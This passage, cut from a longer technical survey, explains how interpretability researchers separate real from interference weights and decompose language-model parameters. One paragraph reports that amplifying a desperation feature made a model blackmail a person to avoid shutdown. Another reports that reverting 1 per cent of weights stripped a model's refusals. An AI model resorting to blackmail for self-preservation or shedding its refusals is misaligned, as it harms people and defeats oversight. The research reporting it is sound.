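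Anthropic's interpretability work focuses mainly on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. Olah and colleagues think that real weights probably matter much more for alignment than interference weights do. If a model had learned to deceive its users because deception helped it in training, the responsible connections would have lowered the loss, so they would count as real. But Olah and colleagues say they are not fully convinced that interference weights can be ignored, and that whether anyone can give a global account of a large model may depend on this question.

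The main reason for doubt is that interference weights still affect what the network computes. On ordinary inputs, the ReLU removes many of their effects, and few unrelated features are active at once. But someone who chooses the input can make many small effects add up. This could explain adversarial examples, which are inputs changed too slightly for a person to notice, but in a way that makes a network give a wrong answer.

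In the example of 100 features in 20 dimensions, if the interference is spread evenly, the squares of the connections into any one feature, including its connection to itself, add up to n/m = 5. An attacker who adjusts all the inputs in proportion to these connections moves the feature's total √5, or about 2.2, times as far as a change of the same size could without superposition. The squared error is then five times as large, which matches the number of features per dimension. This calculation leaves out the bias and the ReLU. In experiments with similar networks, Elhage and colleagues found that vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and that it closely followed the number of features per dimension.

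Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the link between superposition and vulnerability to adversarial attacks in both directions. They trained 30 networks with 100 features in 20 dimensions, and varied superposition by changing how often the features appeared. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, apart from a dip where the features formed opposite pairs. When they trained networks to resist attacks, superposition fell. In one comparison, the average interference between features was about twice as high in the ordinary network as in the resistant one.

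Gorton and Lewis's evidence from real networks is less direct. They could not change superposition in ResNet18, an image classifier, so they compared versions that other researchers had trained to resist attacks of different strengths. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more resistant versions more accurately, which they take as a sign of less superposition. A strong attack also raised the average number of active features in the last stage they studied from 126 to 351, as expected if attacks work by disturbing many features at once.

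In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) used the overlaps between class directions to calculate the best attack on small networks that had to pick the class with the most evidence. An ordinary attack algorithm found nearly the same attack, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. They also trained image classifiers on ten classes and tested whether the overlaps predicted how an attack would affect the scores of classes that were neither its starting point nor its target. The correlation was 0.89 with two dimensions before the final layer and 0.16 with ten. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but do not claim that it is the only cause.

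These experiments also weaken the idea that interference differs from one training run to the next. The image classifiers developed similar patterns of overlap regardless of random seed, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.99 for the ten-class networks. Stevinson and colleagues traced this to the data. When the inputs to their small networks were independent, as in Olah and colleagues' experiments, the arrangement varied and only 5 per cent of attacks on one network worked on another. With strongly correlated inputs, the arrangement was nearly always the same and 98 per cent of attacks transferred. *Signal in the Noise*, by Gong, Lai and colleagues, likewise reports that polysemantic structure in large language models is not random and carries over between models.

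Concepts in real images and texts are correlated, so a connection that appears in every training run may still be interference, and it may also be partly useful. In the image classifiers, "cat" and "dog" had similar directions, presumably because cats and dogs look alike. It is hard to say how much of the connection between them is an error.

Whether a weight serves a function depends on the data. Olah and colleagues trained a toy network on two sets of 100 features, where features from different sets never appeared together. The connections between the sets varied more than those within a set, and some were very large and negative. These negative connections do no harm on the training data and may even cancel other interference, but on an input that mixes the two sets, they could hide a feature that is present.

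The same weight can be harmless on the training data and harmful on other inputs under the ablation definition, so calling it a bug or a useful connection requires choosing a set of inputs first. Deleting every weight that does not lower the loss on ordinary text gives a simpler account of how the model handles that text, but the account may fail on unusual inputs, including those an attacker would look for.

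## Measuring which connections matter

Researchers have to find interference weights before they can leave them out. Ablating every connection would take too much computation, so they rank connections with measures that require less and study the highest-ranked ones.

The easiest measure to compute is the absolute value of the virtual weight V. But V depends on an arbitrary scale, as a weight between neurons does. A feature whose activations are twice as large needs virtual weights only half the size to have the same effect. A large weight also does nothing if its two features are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues took 1,000 features from 18L and checked which pairs were ever active together in about 150 million tokens of text. Even among the largest positive weights, above the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion connected features that were never active together. More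 text might reveal a use for some of these weights, so Ameisen and colleagues regard the result as suggesting interference but not proving it.

### Counting how often a connection is used

On a single token, a source feature adds its activation times V to the target's input. Dunefsky and colleagues used this product to trace circuits. Ameisen and colleagues average it over a large body of text to get the expected residual attribution, or ERA:

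ERA = V × the average of (aₛ × [aₜ > 0])

Here aₛ and aₜ are the activations of the source and the target, and [aₜ > 0] is 1 when the target is active and 0 otherwise. A token adds nothing to the average unless both features are active on it.

Weak activations are often polysemantic, so a token on which the target is barely active says little about the target's main meaning. Ameisen and colleagues therefore introduced a target-weighted version, TWERA:

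TWERA = V × the average of (aₛ × aₜ) ÷ the average of aₜ

The part after V is the source's average activation, with each token counted in proportion to how active the target is.

Suppose a text has 10,000 tokens and a feature for chess is active on 53 of them. It has strength 4 on 49 tokens and strength 1 on the other four, so its activations add up to 200. A feature for wallpaper has a virtual weight of 2 to the chess feature, but the two are active together on only one token, where wallpaper has strength 3 and chess has strength 1. A feature for board games has a virtual weight of only 0.2 to the chess feature, but it is active at strength 3 on 40 of the tokens where chess has strength 4.

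| | Wallpaper → chess | Board games → chess |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual weight | 2 | 0.2 |
| ERA | 2 × 3/10,000 = 0.0006 | 0.2 × 120/10,000 = 0.0024 |
| TWERA | 2 × 3/200 = 0.03 | 0.2 × 480/200 = 0.48 |

The wallpaper connection is ten times as large as the board games connection. But the board games connection matters four times as much by ERA and 16 times as much by TWERA. The TWERA ratio is higher because chess is so weakly active on the one token it shares with wallpaper.

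Both measures remove the arbitrary scale of the source, because rescaling a source to halve its virtual weight doubles its activation. They still depend on the scale of the target, so they are better for ranking the inputs to one feature than for comparing inputs to different features.

Ameisen and colleagues tried TWERA on the feature that makes 18L name a game. That feature's largest virtual weights mostly came from features with no clear link to games. When they sorted the same connections by TWERA, many more of the top ones made sense. Two connections that already made sense in the original list, to another feature for naming games and to one for ultimate frisbee, stayed near the top, while many of the unrelated ones dropped out.

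TWERA removes large interference weights, but Ameisen and colleagues found that it also gives high values to many extremely small virtual weights, so the ranking depends heavily on which features occur together. In the chess example, a feature active at strength 3 throughout every passage about chess would need a virtual weight of only 0.01 to match the wallpaper connection's TWERA of 0.03. Two features can occur together because they respond to the same texts, even if neither has much effect on the other. ERA and TWERA also leave out all effects that travel through attention.

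Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, object that TWERA is sensitive to the choice of texts because it departs from the raw weights. Their method starts from the weights. For each transcoder feature, they keep only the incoming connections whose weights are at least three standard deviations from the average. They use these connections to list the tokens that should activate the feature, then run the model on each token and discard any that do not activate it.

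This gave confirmed descriptions for 58.8 per cent of the features in GPT-2 small, 32.7 per cent in Gemma 2 2B and 25.4 per cent in Llama 3.2 1B. Most of the rest seem to depend on context, which a test on single tokens cannot capture. The method also assumes that meaningful weights are larger than interference, but many of the useful weights of Anthropic's base64 feature were not.

### Using connections to predict the effect of a feature

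A list of connections can become easier to read without becoming more accurate. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Purvi Goel, Isaac Kauvar and Nicholas Turner tested whether TWERA helps predict the effects of steering a feature, which means raising or lowering its activation while the model runs.

Prompting the model to name the colour of grass in one word activates two cross-layer transcoder features that look alike. Both respond to "green" in passages of code about the colour, and both directly raise the scores of green-related tokens. Inhibiting one changes the model's answer from "green" to "red", but inhibiting the other has no effect.

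The features' strongest outgoing connections, ranked by TWERA, suggest why. The feature that affects the answer connects to features for naming colours in several languages, including one that makes the model say "green". The feature with no effect connects mainly to features for hex codes, which represent colours as strings of digits and letters. When Goel and colleagues then asked the model for the hex value of green, inhibiting the hex-code feature did change the answer, from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

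They repeated the comparison with ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, inhibiting one feature changed the model's answer to a particular prompt and inhibiting the others did not. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features by how likely inhibiting each one was to change the answer, and varied the information it received. The score is (rank of the correct feature − 1) / (number of features − 1). Ranking the correct feature first scores 0, and random guessing averages 0.5.

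| Information about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the tokens it directly promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its top connections by TWERA | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The connections helped more than the promoted tokens did, but the task remained hard. In a group of four, a score of 0.457 corresponds to an average rank of about 2.4 for the correct feature, and a score of 0.355 to about 2.1. The sample was also small, with only ten groups. Goel and colleagues did not test connections ranked by raw size, so the result is stronger evidence for looking at a feature's connections than for using TWERA in particular.

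They also applied the method to several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5. In the test scenario, an AI assistant can avoid being shut down by blackmailing the person responsible, which the model normally refuses to do. Only one of the features had connections that suggested acting on desperation, while the others connected to features for discussing it. Increasing that feature made the model blackmail the person, but increasing any of the others had no effect.

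### Connections that keep a feature inactive

Some of the most important connections in a network are inhibitory, and measures based on features being active together handle them badly. Ameisen and colleagues found one such circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features for well-known people and things suppress features for being unable to answer a question. When the model recognizes Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features stay inactive, which is partly why it answers.

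Suppose a "known person" feature, active at strength 3, suppresses a "can't answer" feature whose input would otherwise be 2. With a virtual weight of −0.5, the input falls to 0.5 and the target stays active, so this token contributes −1.5 to the ERA calculation. With a weight of −5, the input falls to −13 and the target turns off, so [aₜ > 0] is 0 and the token contributes nothing. A connection that always turns its target off therefore has an ERA and a TWERA of zero, while a weaker connection that never does gets a score larger in magnitude.

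The same problem arises when researchers study single neurons. *What is Missing?* (2026) points out that standard attribution methods, which divide an output among the parts of an input, can reveal inhibition only by concepts present in that input. It also notes that feature visualization normally searches for images that make a neuron fire more, and these images contain as little as possible of whatever inhibits it. One remedy is to search for images that make the neuron fire less.

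Ameisen and colleagues compared pairs of prompts, such as one about Michael Jordan and one about an invented "Michael Batkin", and looked at features active on at least one prompt in each pair. This method works when a researcher already suspects what is being suppressed, but it does not score every connection in a model.

### Measuring the effect on the output and the loss

A connection that is often in use may still make no difference to the model's predictions, because other connections outweigh it or its effects never reach the output. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) therefore measure effects at the output. They define effectiveness as how much a connection changes the predictions, and helpfulness as how much worse the predictions become without it.

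The formula for effectiveness is

effectiveness = ½ × the average of Varₚ(a)

where a lists how much the connection adds to the score of each possible next token, and Varₚ(a) is the variance of those amounts when each token counts in proportion to its predicted probability p. The variance is the right quantity because adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. The result approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, between the predictions with and without the connection. Turner and colleagues call it Fisher effectiveness, after the Fisher information matrix that gives the variance. Its unit is the nat, which is also the unit of the loss. If the loss on a token rises by 1 nat, the model has given the correct token about 2.7 times less probability.

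For a connection that goes directly to the score of one token, the formula becomes

effectiveness = ½ × w² × the average of s²p(1 − p)

where w is the weight, s is the source's activation and p is the probability of that token. Take a source with an activation of 1. A weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 0.5 has an effectiveness of 0.125 (the exact divergence is 0.120). A weight of 3 to a token with a probability of 0.0001 has an effectiveness of only 0.00045, because the token is so unlikely that even a large change in its score hardly affects the predictions.

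Turner and colleagues calculate what a feature's activation would be without a given connection into it. This detects the inhibition that ERA and TWERA miss. Without the weight of −5, the "can't answer" feature's activation would rise from 0 to 2, and the measure includes the effect of that change on the output.

Effectiveness has no sign, so a connection that makes the predictions much worse can score as highly as one that makes them much better. Helpfulness is the average increase in the loss when one ablates the connection, the same quantity that separates real weights from interference in the ablation definition. For a connection that goes directly to one token's score, the change in the loss at one position is

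log(1 − p(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw (if the token is correct)

with the final sw left out if the token is not correct. Suppose that p is 0.2 and the connection adds 1 to the score. If the token is wrong, removing the connection lowers the loss by 0.135 nats. If the token is correct, removing the connection raises the loss by 0.865 nats. A connection that always operates under these conditions is helpful overall if its token is correct more than 13.5 per cent of the time.

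Most connections likewise help on some tokens and hurt on others. The average effect is small compared with this variation, so determining its sign takes a very large amount of text. No such shortcut exists for connections that end at a feature or affect attention, so each ablation requires running the rest of the model again. Like the ablation definition, helpfulness tests one connection at a time and depends on the choice of text.

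### Cheap measures in a toy model

Olah and colleagues could ablate every connection in their toy model of interference weights, so they compared helpfulness with some of the measures that take less compute. They counted a connection as real if removing it increased the loss by more than 0.0001. They ranked all the connections by raw size, expected attribution, target-weighted attribution, and how often both ends were active together, regardless of the weight.

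For each ranking, they plotted precision (the share of selected connections that are real) against recall (the share of real connections selected). But recall counts all real connections equally, whether they barely matter or the network depends on them. When they replaced recall with the share of the total effect on loss that the selected connections account for, the results looked much more promising. The real connections missed by the measures that take little compute seem mostly unimportant. However, this calculation adds up the effects of removing connections one at a time, and removing many at once may have a different effect.

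Arora and colleagues tested that directly by removing many connections at once from their replication of the toy model. They also added two measures that need more computation. Expected gradients averages the effect of small changes to a connection at random points between zero and its full strength. Matryoshka attribution, their own method, learns a score for every connection. Each training step chooses at random how many connections to keep, reduces the lowest-scoring ones towards zero, and adjusts the scores to lower the resulting loss.

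Both methods did far better than the four low-compute measures, including at finding the connections with the largest effects on the loss. When Arora and colleagues removed many connections at once, a version of Matryoshka attribution gave the best ranking. It even ranked the interference weights by usefulness, which varies because some of them partly cancel others.

These results come from a network with 16,384 connections. Arora and colleagues have also used Matryoshka attribution on a large language model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but there they ranked changes in ordinary weights rather than connections between features. This model is a version of Llama 3.1 8B that learned to refuse harmful requests through further training. Restoring 1 per cent of its weights to their values before that training removed the refusals while preserving its other abilities. This result identifies weights that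 matter for refusal but doesn't explain what any of them means.

### A small transformer as 331 million connections

Turner and colleagues wanted to study interference in a network that had learned from real text but was small enough for measurements that take a lot of compute. They trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters on English text and computer code, without the usual rescaling of the residual stream. They then trained a transcoder with 4,096 features to imitate the transformer's MLP, and added back its error so that the output stayed exactly the same.

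Multiplying out the matrices rewrites the model as virtual weights between tokens, features and the scores of possible next tokens. The table counts the 4,096 tokens and 1,024 text positions together as inputs. Each of the four attention heads has its own weights.

| Family of connections | Millions of weights |
|---|---|
| Current token to next-token scores | 21.0 |
| Features to next-token scores | 16.8 |
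| Attended tokens to next-token scores | 83.9 |
| Current token to features | 21.0 |
| Attended tokens to features | 83.9 |
| Pairs of tokens, setting how much one attends to the other | 104.9 |

There are about 331 million connections in total, more than a hundred times the number of parameters in the original model. They all pass through a residual stream with only 256 dimensions, so most of them cannot vary independently.

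The model correctly predicts the final "E" in "ACETYLCHOLINE" after the token "IN". It does this by adding the scores from three paths. The direct path from the current token and its position gives its highest score to "Mrs", the path through attention to "ely", and the path through the MLP to "ATION". "E" isn't first on any path, but it scores fairly high on all three, so it has the highest total.

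On the direct path, the largest weight from the token "IN" goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Turner and colleagues found that this weight is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN", because other paths give "utions" such low scores that it remains improbable. When they sorted the weights by effectiveness instead of size, "utions" disappeared from the top of the list and "E" rose to second place, behind "T". The other leading tokens were also plausible endings in capitals.

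Large weights are not always misleading. One feature in the same model responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights raise the scores of a Chinese full stop and of tokens that begin Chinese characters. These weights are helpful, and sorting by effectiveness instead of size hardly changes which weights come first.

A feature for word endings in European languages, especially French, is a harder case. Its largest weights go to tokens in Arabic script, and these weights are ineffective or harmful. Sorting by effectiveness moves them down the list, but some harmful weights still rank high among the helpful ones. In general, helpful and harmful weights occur at every size.

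Another feature, which responds to line breaks in blocks of computer code, shows how important inhibition can be. Its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, but it also gets a second input from positions through attention. The two inputs nearly cancel, leaving a roughly constant amount, so the large weights alone would wrongly suggest that the feature detects certain positions. The weight from the line-break token is small and positive. The strongest negative weights come from other kinds of white space, such as runs of blanks.

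The most effective weights explained the feature better. Attention to nearby code raises the feature's input at both line breaks and other white space. The negative weights prevent the feature from firing at other white space, so it responds mainly to line breaks. A measure that counted only tokens on which the feature was active would have missed most of this.

### What happens when weights are removed

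Turner and colleagues calculated the effectiveness of all 331 million weights over about 537 million tokens. The values ranged over ten orders of magnitude, with no gap between effective and ineffective weights. To compare effectiveness with helpfulness, they measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights over a billion tokens, choosing a sample that included many of the most effective weights.

As expected, the least effective weights had almost no influence on the loss. Among weights of moderate effectiveness, some were helpful and others harmful. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, and in every family the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. This fits the way training works, since a harmful weight with a large effect on the predictions raises the loss noticeably and training is likely to change it, while one with a tiny effect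 can survive.

They then removed weights from the whole model, starting with the least effective. Removing 70 per cent raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, and removing 85 per cent raised it by about 0.07. The complete model's loss is 4.94 nats lower than that of a model that gives every token the same probability, so the increase of 0.07 is about 1.4 per cent of that improvement. Removing the smallest weights first raised the loss much more at every stage.

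Even so, 15 per cent of the 331 million virtual weights is about 50 million, while the original model had 2.9 million parameters. When Turner and colleagues kept only 1 per cent of the virtual weights, roughly the original number of parameters, performance suffered badly.

### Why the choice of features is the obstacle

Helpfulness suggests that a more accurate measure of which connections matter would not make the model much sparser. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6 per cent had positive average helpfulness, though many of these averages were too small to distinguish from zero. Counting only the weights whose effect was statistically clear still left tens of per cent of all weights, or tens of millions. If that many connections each make the predictions slightly better, a measure that correctly identifies the useful ones will keep them all.

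Turner and colleagues therefore attribute the problem to the basis, the set of units between which they draw the connections. The same computation can need many connections between one set of units and few between another. Suppose that 500 tokens can end a word and 1,000 can begin one. Connecting every ending to every beginning takes 500,000 weights, each of which may be helpful. A single unit for "a new word starts here" could do the same job with 500 weights into it and 1,000 out of it. Nobody could find these 1,500 weights by ranking the 500,000, because they all connect to a unit that is not in the original set.

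On this view, interference is only part of what makes virtual weights hard to read. Removing it leaves many real connections, and a lot of them may be fragments of a simpler pattern. Turner and colleagues suggest the model may group tokens by language or part of speech. They also say that their transcoder has several polysemantic features and that the four attention heads are probably polysemantic too.

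The sample also gives some reason for hope, because helpfulness is concentrated in a small share of the weights. Turner and colleagues estimate that about 2.4 per cent of the weights account for 90 per cent of the total positive helpfulness, and about 13.6 per cent account for 99 per cent. The 2.4 per cent would be about 8 million weights, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. That might be acceptable if most of these weights were easy to understand, but finding them would require measuring the helpfulness of every weight, which takes a lot of computation even in a model this small.

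These percentages come from adding up the effects of separate ablations, so they do not establish how well the model would work with only those weights. The case against better measures has the same weakness. Two weights that cancel each other's side effects can each look helpful only because the other is there, and removing both could then do little harm. A method that learns which weights to remove together, like that of Arora and colleagues, might therefore find a smaller set than the 47.6 per cent figure implies. They tested their method on the toy model, where the correct features were known in advance, but not on this transformer.

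A better ranking could remove such redundant weights, but it could not add a missing unit like "a new word starts here". Turner and colleagues instead propose using effectiveness and helpfulness to compare possible bases. In a good basis, most weights would be ineffective or harmful, and the few others would be worth reading. The units need not be features of the activations, since parameter decomposition looks for them in the weights.

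## Splitting the weights into parts with separate functions

Parameter decomposition represents a network's weights as a sum of parts, chosen so that the network needs only a few of them for any one input. A single weight is then the sum of the values that parts with different functions contribute to it.

### The cat and car matrix in two parts

In the example with cats and cars, the matrix from the A neurons to the B neurons was the identity. It splits into one part that handles cats and one that handles cars:

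| Weight | Cat part | Car part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1→B1 | 4/3 | −1/3 | 1 |
| A2→B1 | −2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| A1→B2 | 2/3 | −2/3 | 0 |
| A2→B2 | −1/3 | 4/3 | 1 |

The cat part is the pet pattern (2, 1), written as a column, times the row (2/3, −1/3). The row gives 1 for a cat and 0 for a car. A matrix of this form has rank one, so it reads a single direction from its input and writes a single direction to its output.

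The weight of 1 from A1 to B1 is therefore 4/3 for cats minus 1/3 for cars. The weight from A2 to B1 is zero because each part has a connection there and the two cancel. Anyone reading the weights one at a time would wrongly conclude that these neurons aren't connected.

A cat gives the A neurons activations of (2, 1). The cat part turns these into (2, 1), the correct output, and the car part turns them into (0, 0), so removing the car part doesn't change the output for a cat image. Removing the cat part stops the network from registering cats as pets but doesn't affect how it handles cars, whereas deleting the A1→B1 weight changed all four connections. The four-weight edit that strengthened cat→pet by 0.3 was 0.3 times the cat part.

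Nothing in the identity matrix itself favours this split. One could also put the A1→B1 weight in one part and the A2→B2 weight in the other. Both parts would again have rank one, but a cat activates both A neurons, so every image would need both parts. The cat and car parts are preferable because of the images, and only if the images separate the two concepts. If every photograph showed a cat and a car at equal strength, the A neurons would always be equally active, and one part with 1/2 in all four places would give the same output as the full matrix. A decomposition method would then return a single "cat and car" part.

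The split does not depend on what B1 and B2 represent. A rank-one part that outputs zero for cars has to read the A neurons in the proportions (2/3, −1/3), and its output for a cat has to be the same as the full matrix's. The split therefore does not determine whether that output means one pet, or two units of pet and one of vehicle.

### Learning the parts

The first method to learn such parts is attribution-based parameter decomposition, or APD, which Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. Their example is a network that has learned that the sky is blue. The weights that store this fact may be scattered across several layers, but together they form one part of the network's full list of weights. When the network doesn't need the fact to process an input, setting that part to zero should not change the output. Braun and colleagues call such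 a part a mechanism.

APD starts with a fixed number of parts, each as large as the whole network, and trains them to add up to the network's weights. For each input, it uses gradients to estimate how much each part affects the output. It then runs the network with only the most influential parts and adjusts them to bring the output closer to the original. A further penalty keeps the rank of the active parts low, because otherwise the whole network could count as a single part.

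Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks whose mechanisms they knew. One was the toy model of superposition, in which a matrix with one column per feature compresses five features into two dimensions. APD recovered five parts, each containing one column. The recovered columns pointed in almost exactly the right directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998, but were about 11 per cent too short. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a matrix into rank-one parts, could have found at most two parts, because the matrix has only two rows.

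Another network computed 100 functions of the form x + ReLU(x) with 50 neurons, so each neuron had to serve several functions. APD found a part for every function. The output hardly changed when the researchers removed half of the parts but kept those for the active inputs, but the error rose sharply when they removed those too. Some parts also partly computed a second function, and this happened more often in a version with the neurons spread over two layers.

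Braun and colleagues think mechanisms could also determine what counts as a feature. If a feature is a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism, then "cat" and "car" are features, but "cat or car" is one only if the network has a mechanism dedicated to it. This is a better test than whether a person can name the property, but like the mechanisms themselves, it depends on the data. If every photograph showed both animals and vehicles, the combined concept would count as a feature.

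### Deciding which parts an input needs

APD is impractical for anything but toy models. Every part takes as much memory as the network, someone has to guess in advance how many parts an input needs, and gradients are often a poor guide to what would happen if a part were missing. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) addressed these problems in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. Their parts are rank-one matrices, called subcomponents, and each belongs to a single weight matrix:

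W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Here v is the direction a subcomponent reads and u is the direction it writes. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for superposition. Subcomponents that are usually needed together can later be grouped into larger parts that span several matrices.

Instead of using gradients, the method trains small networks to predict the causal importance g of each subcomponent on each input, from 0 (removable) to 1 (needed). During training, it multiplies the subcomponent by

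m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 always stays whole. One with g = 0 can end up anywhere between absent and whole, and one with g = 0.2 keeps at least a fifth of its strength. Training pushes the output of this altered network towards the original output. A penalty pushes every g towards zero, so a subcomponent keeps a high importance only where weakening it would do damage.

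Removing all the unneeded parts at once and checking the output is too weak a test. Suppose a decomposition of the cat and car matrix had one copy of the cat part for tabbies, another for Siamese cats, and a third part equal to minus the cat part so that the total came out right. On a tabby, the tabby copy alone gives the correct output, so the decomposition passes even though the network has no separate machinery for tabbies. But if only the negative part is removed, the Siamese copy stays in and the pet signal doubles. The decomposition therefore fails a test that requires *any* subset of the unneeded parts to be removable.

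Bushnaq and colleagues recovered the known mechanisms in all of APD's toy models and in two harder ones that APD could not reliably handle. With language models, random removals were too weak a test, because only certain combinations of removals do serious harm and random sampling rarely selects them. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) report that decompositions trained with random removals still allowed removals that made the output worse than random guessing.

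Their new method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), therefore also runs a search for the values of r that make the output as wrong as possible, and trains the subcomponents to withstand them. It asks for four things:

- The parts add up to the original weights. Any remainder has to be small and always removable.
- Few parts are needed on any input.
- Any subset of the unneeded parts can be removed, wholly or partly, without changing the output much.
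- Each part is simple.

A rank-one matrix isn't necessarily simple, because it can serve two unrelated computations at different times. VPD therefore adds a penalty that is higher for one subcomponent needed on half of all inputs than for two subcomponents each needed on a quarter.

The third requirement can also be too strict. In a network with superposition, hundreds of idle circuits may each add a little noise that normally averages out. An unrestricted search could remove all the circuits whose noise is negative and keep the rest, which would ruin the output even if the decomposition were right. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore limit the search to one set of removals for a whole batch of texts when evaluating a decomposition, so that it has to find flaws that affect many inputs.

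### A language model in ten thousand parts

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices but not its embeddings. After training, 9,972 of the 38,912 available subcomponents were in use. On average, the model needs 205 of them at each position in a text, or about 2 per cent of those in use.

These 205 do not reproduce the model exactly:

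| Version of the model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 |
| Unneeded subcomponents weakened at random | 2.84 |
| Needed subcomponents only | 2.94 |

The difference between 2.71 and 2.94 is larger than it looks, because the original model had already reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12 per cent of its training. The worst-case results are much poorer. After 20 steps of searching for harmful removals, the model's predictions differed from the original's by 0.83 nats, and after 160 steps by 25 nats. So removing some combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents changes the predictions a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how robust a decomposition ought to be, but they expect that much more robustness is possible.

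They compared VPD with transcoders by replacing all four MLPs at once. VPD increased the loss less at every level of sparsity they compared when the transcoders were trained in the usual way, to imitate one layer at a time. A subcomponent isn't equivalent to a transcoder feature, so they counted active units in three ways, and the result was the same each time. But VPD is trained on the model's final output, which gives it an advantage in this test. When the transcoders were also trained on the final output, the best of them did better than VPD.

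That success depended on the test matching the training. In one set-up, each transcoder received the original model's activations, and in another it received activations that earlier transcoders had altered. Transcoders trained for the first set-up raised the loss by as little as 0.18 in that set-up but by about 3 in the second. VPD raised the loss by between 0.32 and 0.42 in both set-ups, and also when only one MLP was replaced. This suggests the transcoders had learned to compensate for particular errors, while the subcomponents came closer to doing what the layers do.

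VPD also seems to avoid feature splitting. When the number of available subcomponents increased eightfold, the number in use stayed nearly constant, at 6,500 to 7,000 by a slightly different count, whereas the transcoders used almost every feature they were given. In a second test, 57 per cent of the features in a small transcoder had more than one close match in a larger one, compared with 2.7 per cent of subcomponents. The 2.7 per cent figure is weaker evidence, because subcomponents from different runs often have no close match at all.

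The lack of matches is itself a problem. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated VPD with different random seeds, the directions that subcomponents write had an average best match of 0.48, where 1 is identical. Transcoders scored 0.81 with their usual training and 0.44 when trained on the final output. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions. If so, the share of a weight that belongs to a given function may depend on which decomposition one finds.

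Unlike transcoders, VPD also splits the attention layers, where a single behaviour often involves several heads. In the model's second layer, for example, one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent together make several heads attend to recent words. Removing the query subcomponent greatly reduced this attention, while removing most of the other subcomponents in the same matrix had very little effect.

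### A pronoun and a bracket

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. To find out how the model makes this prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues recalculated the importances for this prediction alone, again with adversarial removals. 150 subcomponents remained.

Two paths contribute most. One starts at "princess", where the first layer's MLP detects that the word is female. Attention in the last layer then carries this information to "lost". When the researchers removed the subcomponent that delivers it, the model's top prediction became "his". The other path detects the verb "lost" and raises the scores of pronouns that could follow it. One subcomponent on the path from "princess" responds to female names and texts about women, but also to unrelated passages, many of them apparently scientific. It seems to be polysemantic, like the neurons that VPD is meant to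 improve on.

Selecting the circuit without adversarial removals gives a far smaller one, with only six subcomponents that form much the same two paths. With everything else removed, they give "her" a probability of 0.895, well above the full model's. But the probability falls below 0.0005 when an adversarial search determines which of the other subcomponents to put back. The six can produce "her" on their own, but they can't counteract the parts of the model that raise the probability of other words. Bushnaq and colleagues expect the same fault in much of the earlier work that identified a circuit by removing everything outside it. Their larger circuit isn't complete either, since the search can still lower its probability for "her" to 0.443.

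When "prince" replaces "princess", 95 of the 150 subcomponents reappear at the same positions, including those that detect the verb, but the path for femaleness disappears. When the researchers ran the princess sentence with only the six most important subcomponents from the prince sentence, the model predicted "his", which suggests that it uses male pronouns by default.

They also studied how the model closes a bracket. Given "< u , v", the model predicts ">" with a probability of 0.547, and the circuit for this prediction has 158 subcomponents. Two of these, in the MLPs of the last two layers, identify the type of bracket. Without them, the probability of ">" drops to 0.046 and the model prefers other closing marks, such as a round bracket. It still detects that something is open, in the sense that closing marks remain likely.

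Information about the opening bracket reaches "v" in two stages. Attention in the second layer brings some of it forward, which helps trigger a query in the third layer that specifically matches opening marks. The third layer then brings forward more. Neither stage is visible in any one weight or confined to a single attention head.

### Rewriting one part by hand

If a subcomponent has one function, changing it should have one effect. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on emoticons. Six subcomponents in the third layer's MLP respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in a smiley, but little or not at all to the same character elsewhere. The researchers kept the direction one of these subcomponents reads and replaced the direction it writes with one that raises the score of the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

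The matrix they edited has about 2.4 million weights, and this edit can change all of them at once. Two vectors, which together contain 3,840 numbers, determine the pattern of changes. The edit is a larger version of the one that strengthened cat→pet, and no one could have found it by looking at weights individually.

Bushnaq and colleagues compared the hand edit with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which trains a small addition to a matrix from examples. With ten examples, LoRA disturbed nearby words less than the hand edit did but disturbed other text more. With 947 examples, it disturbed both less. They chose emoticons because the model had subcomponents devoted to them, so the experiment is evidence that such edits can work but is little evidence of how often they would.

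### Parts that meet at a neuron

The circuits for "her" and ">" are attribution graphs, so each connection in them holds for only one text. Bushnaq and colleagues state that such a graph does not explain the computation, because nobody could calculate the model's output from the graph alone.

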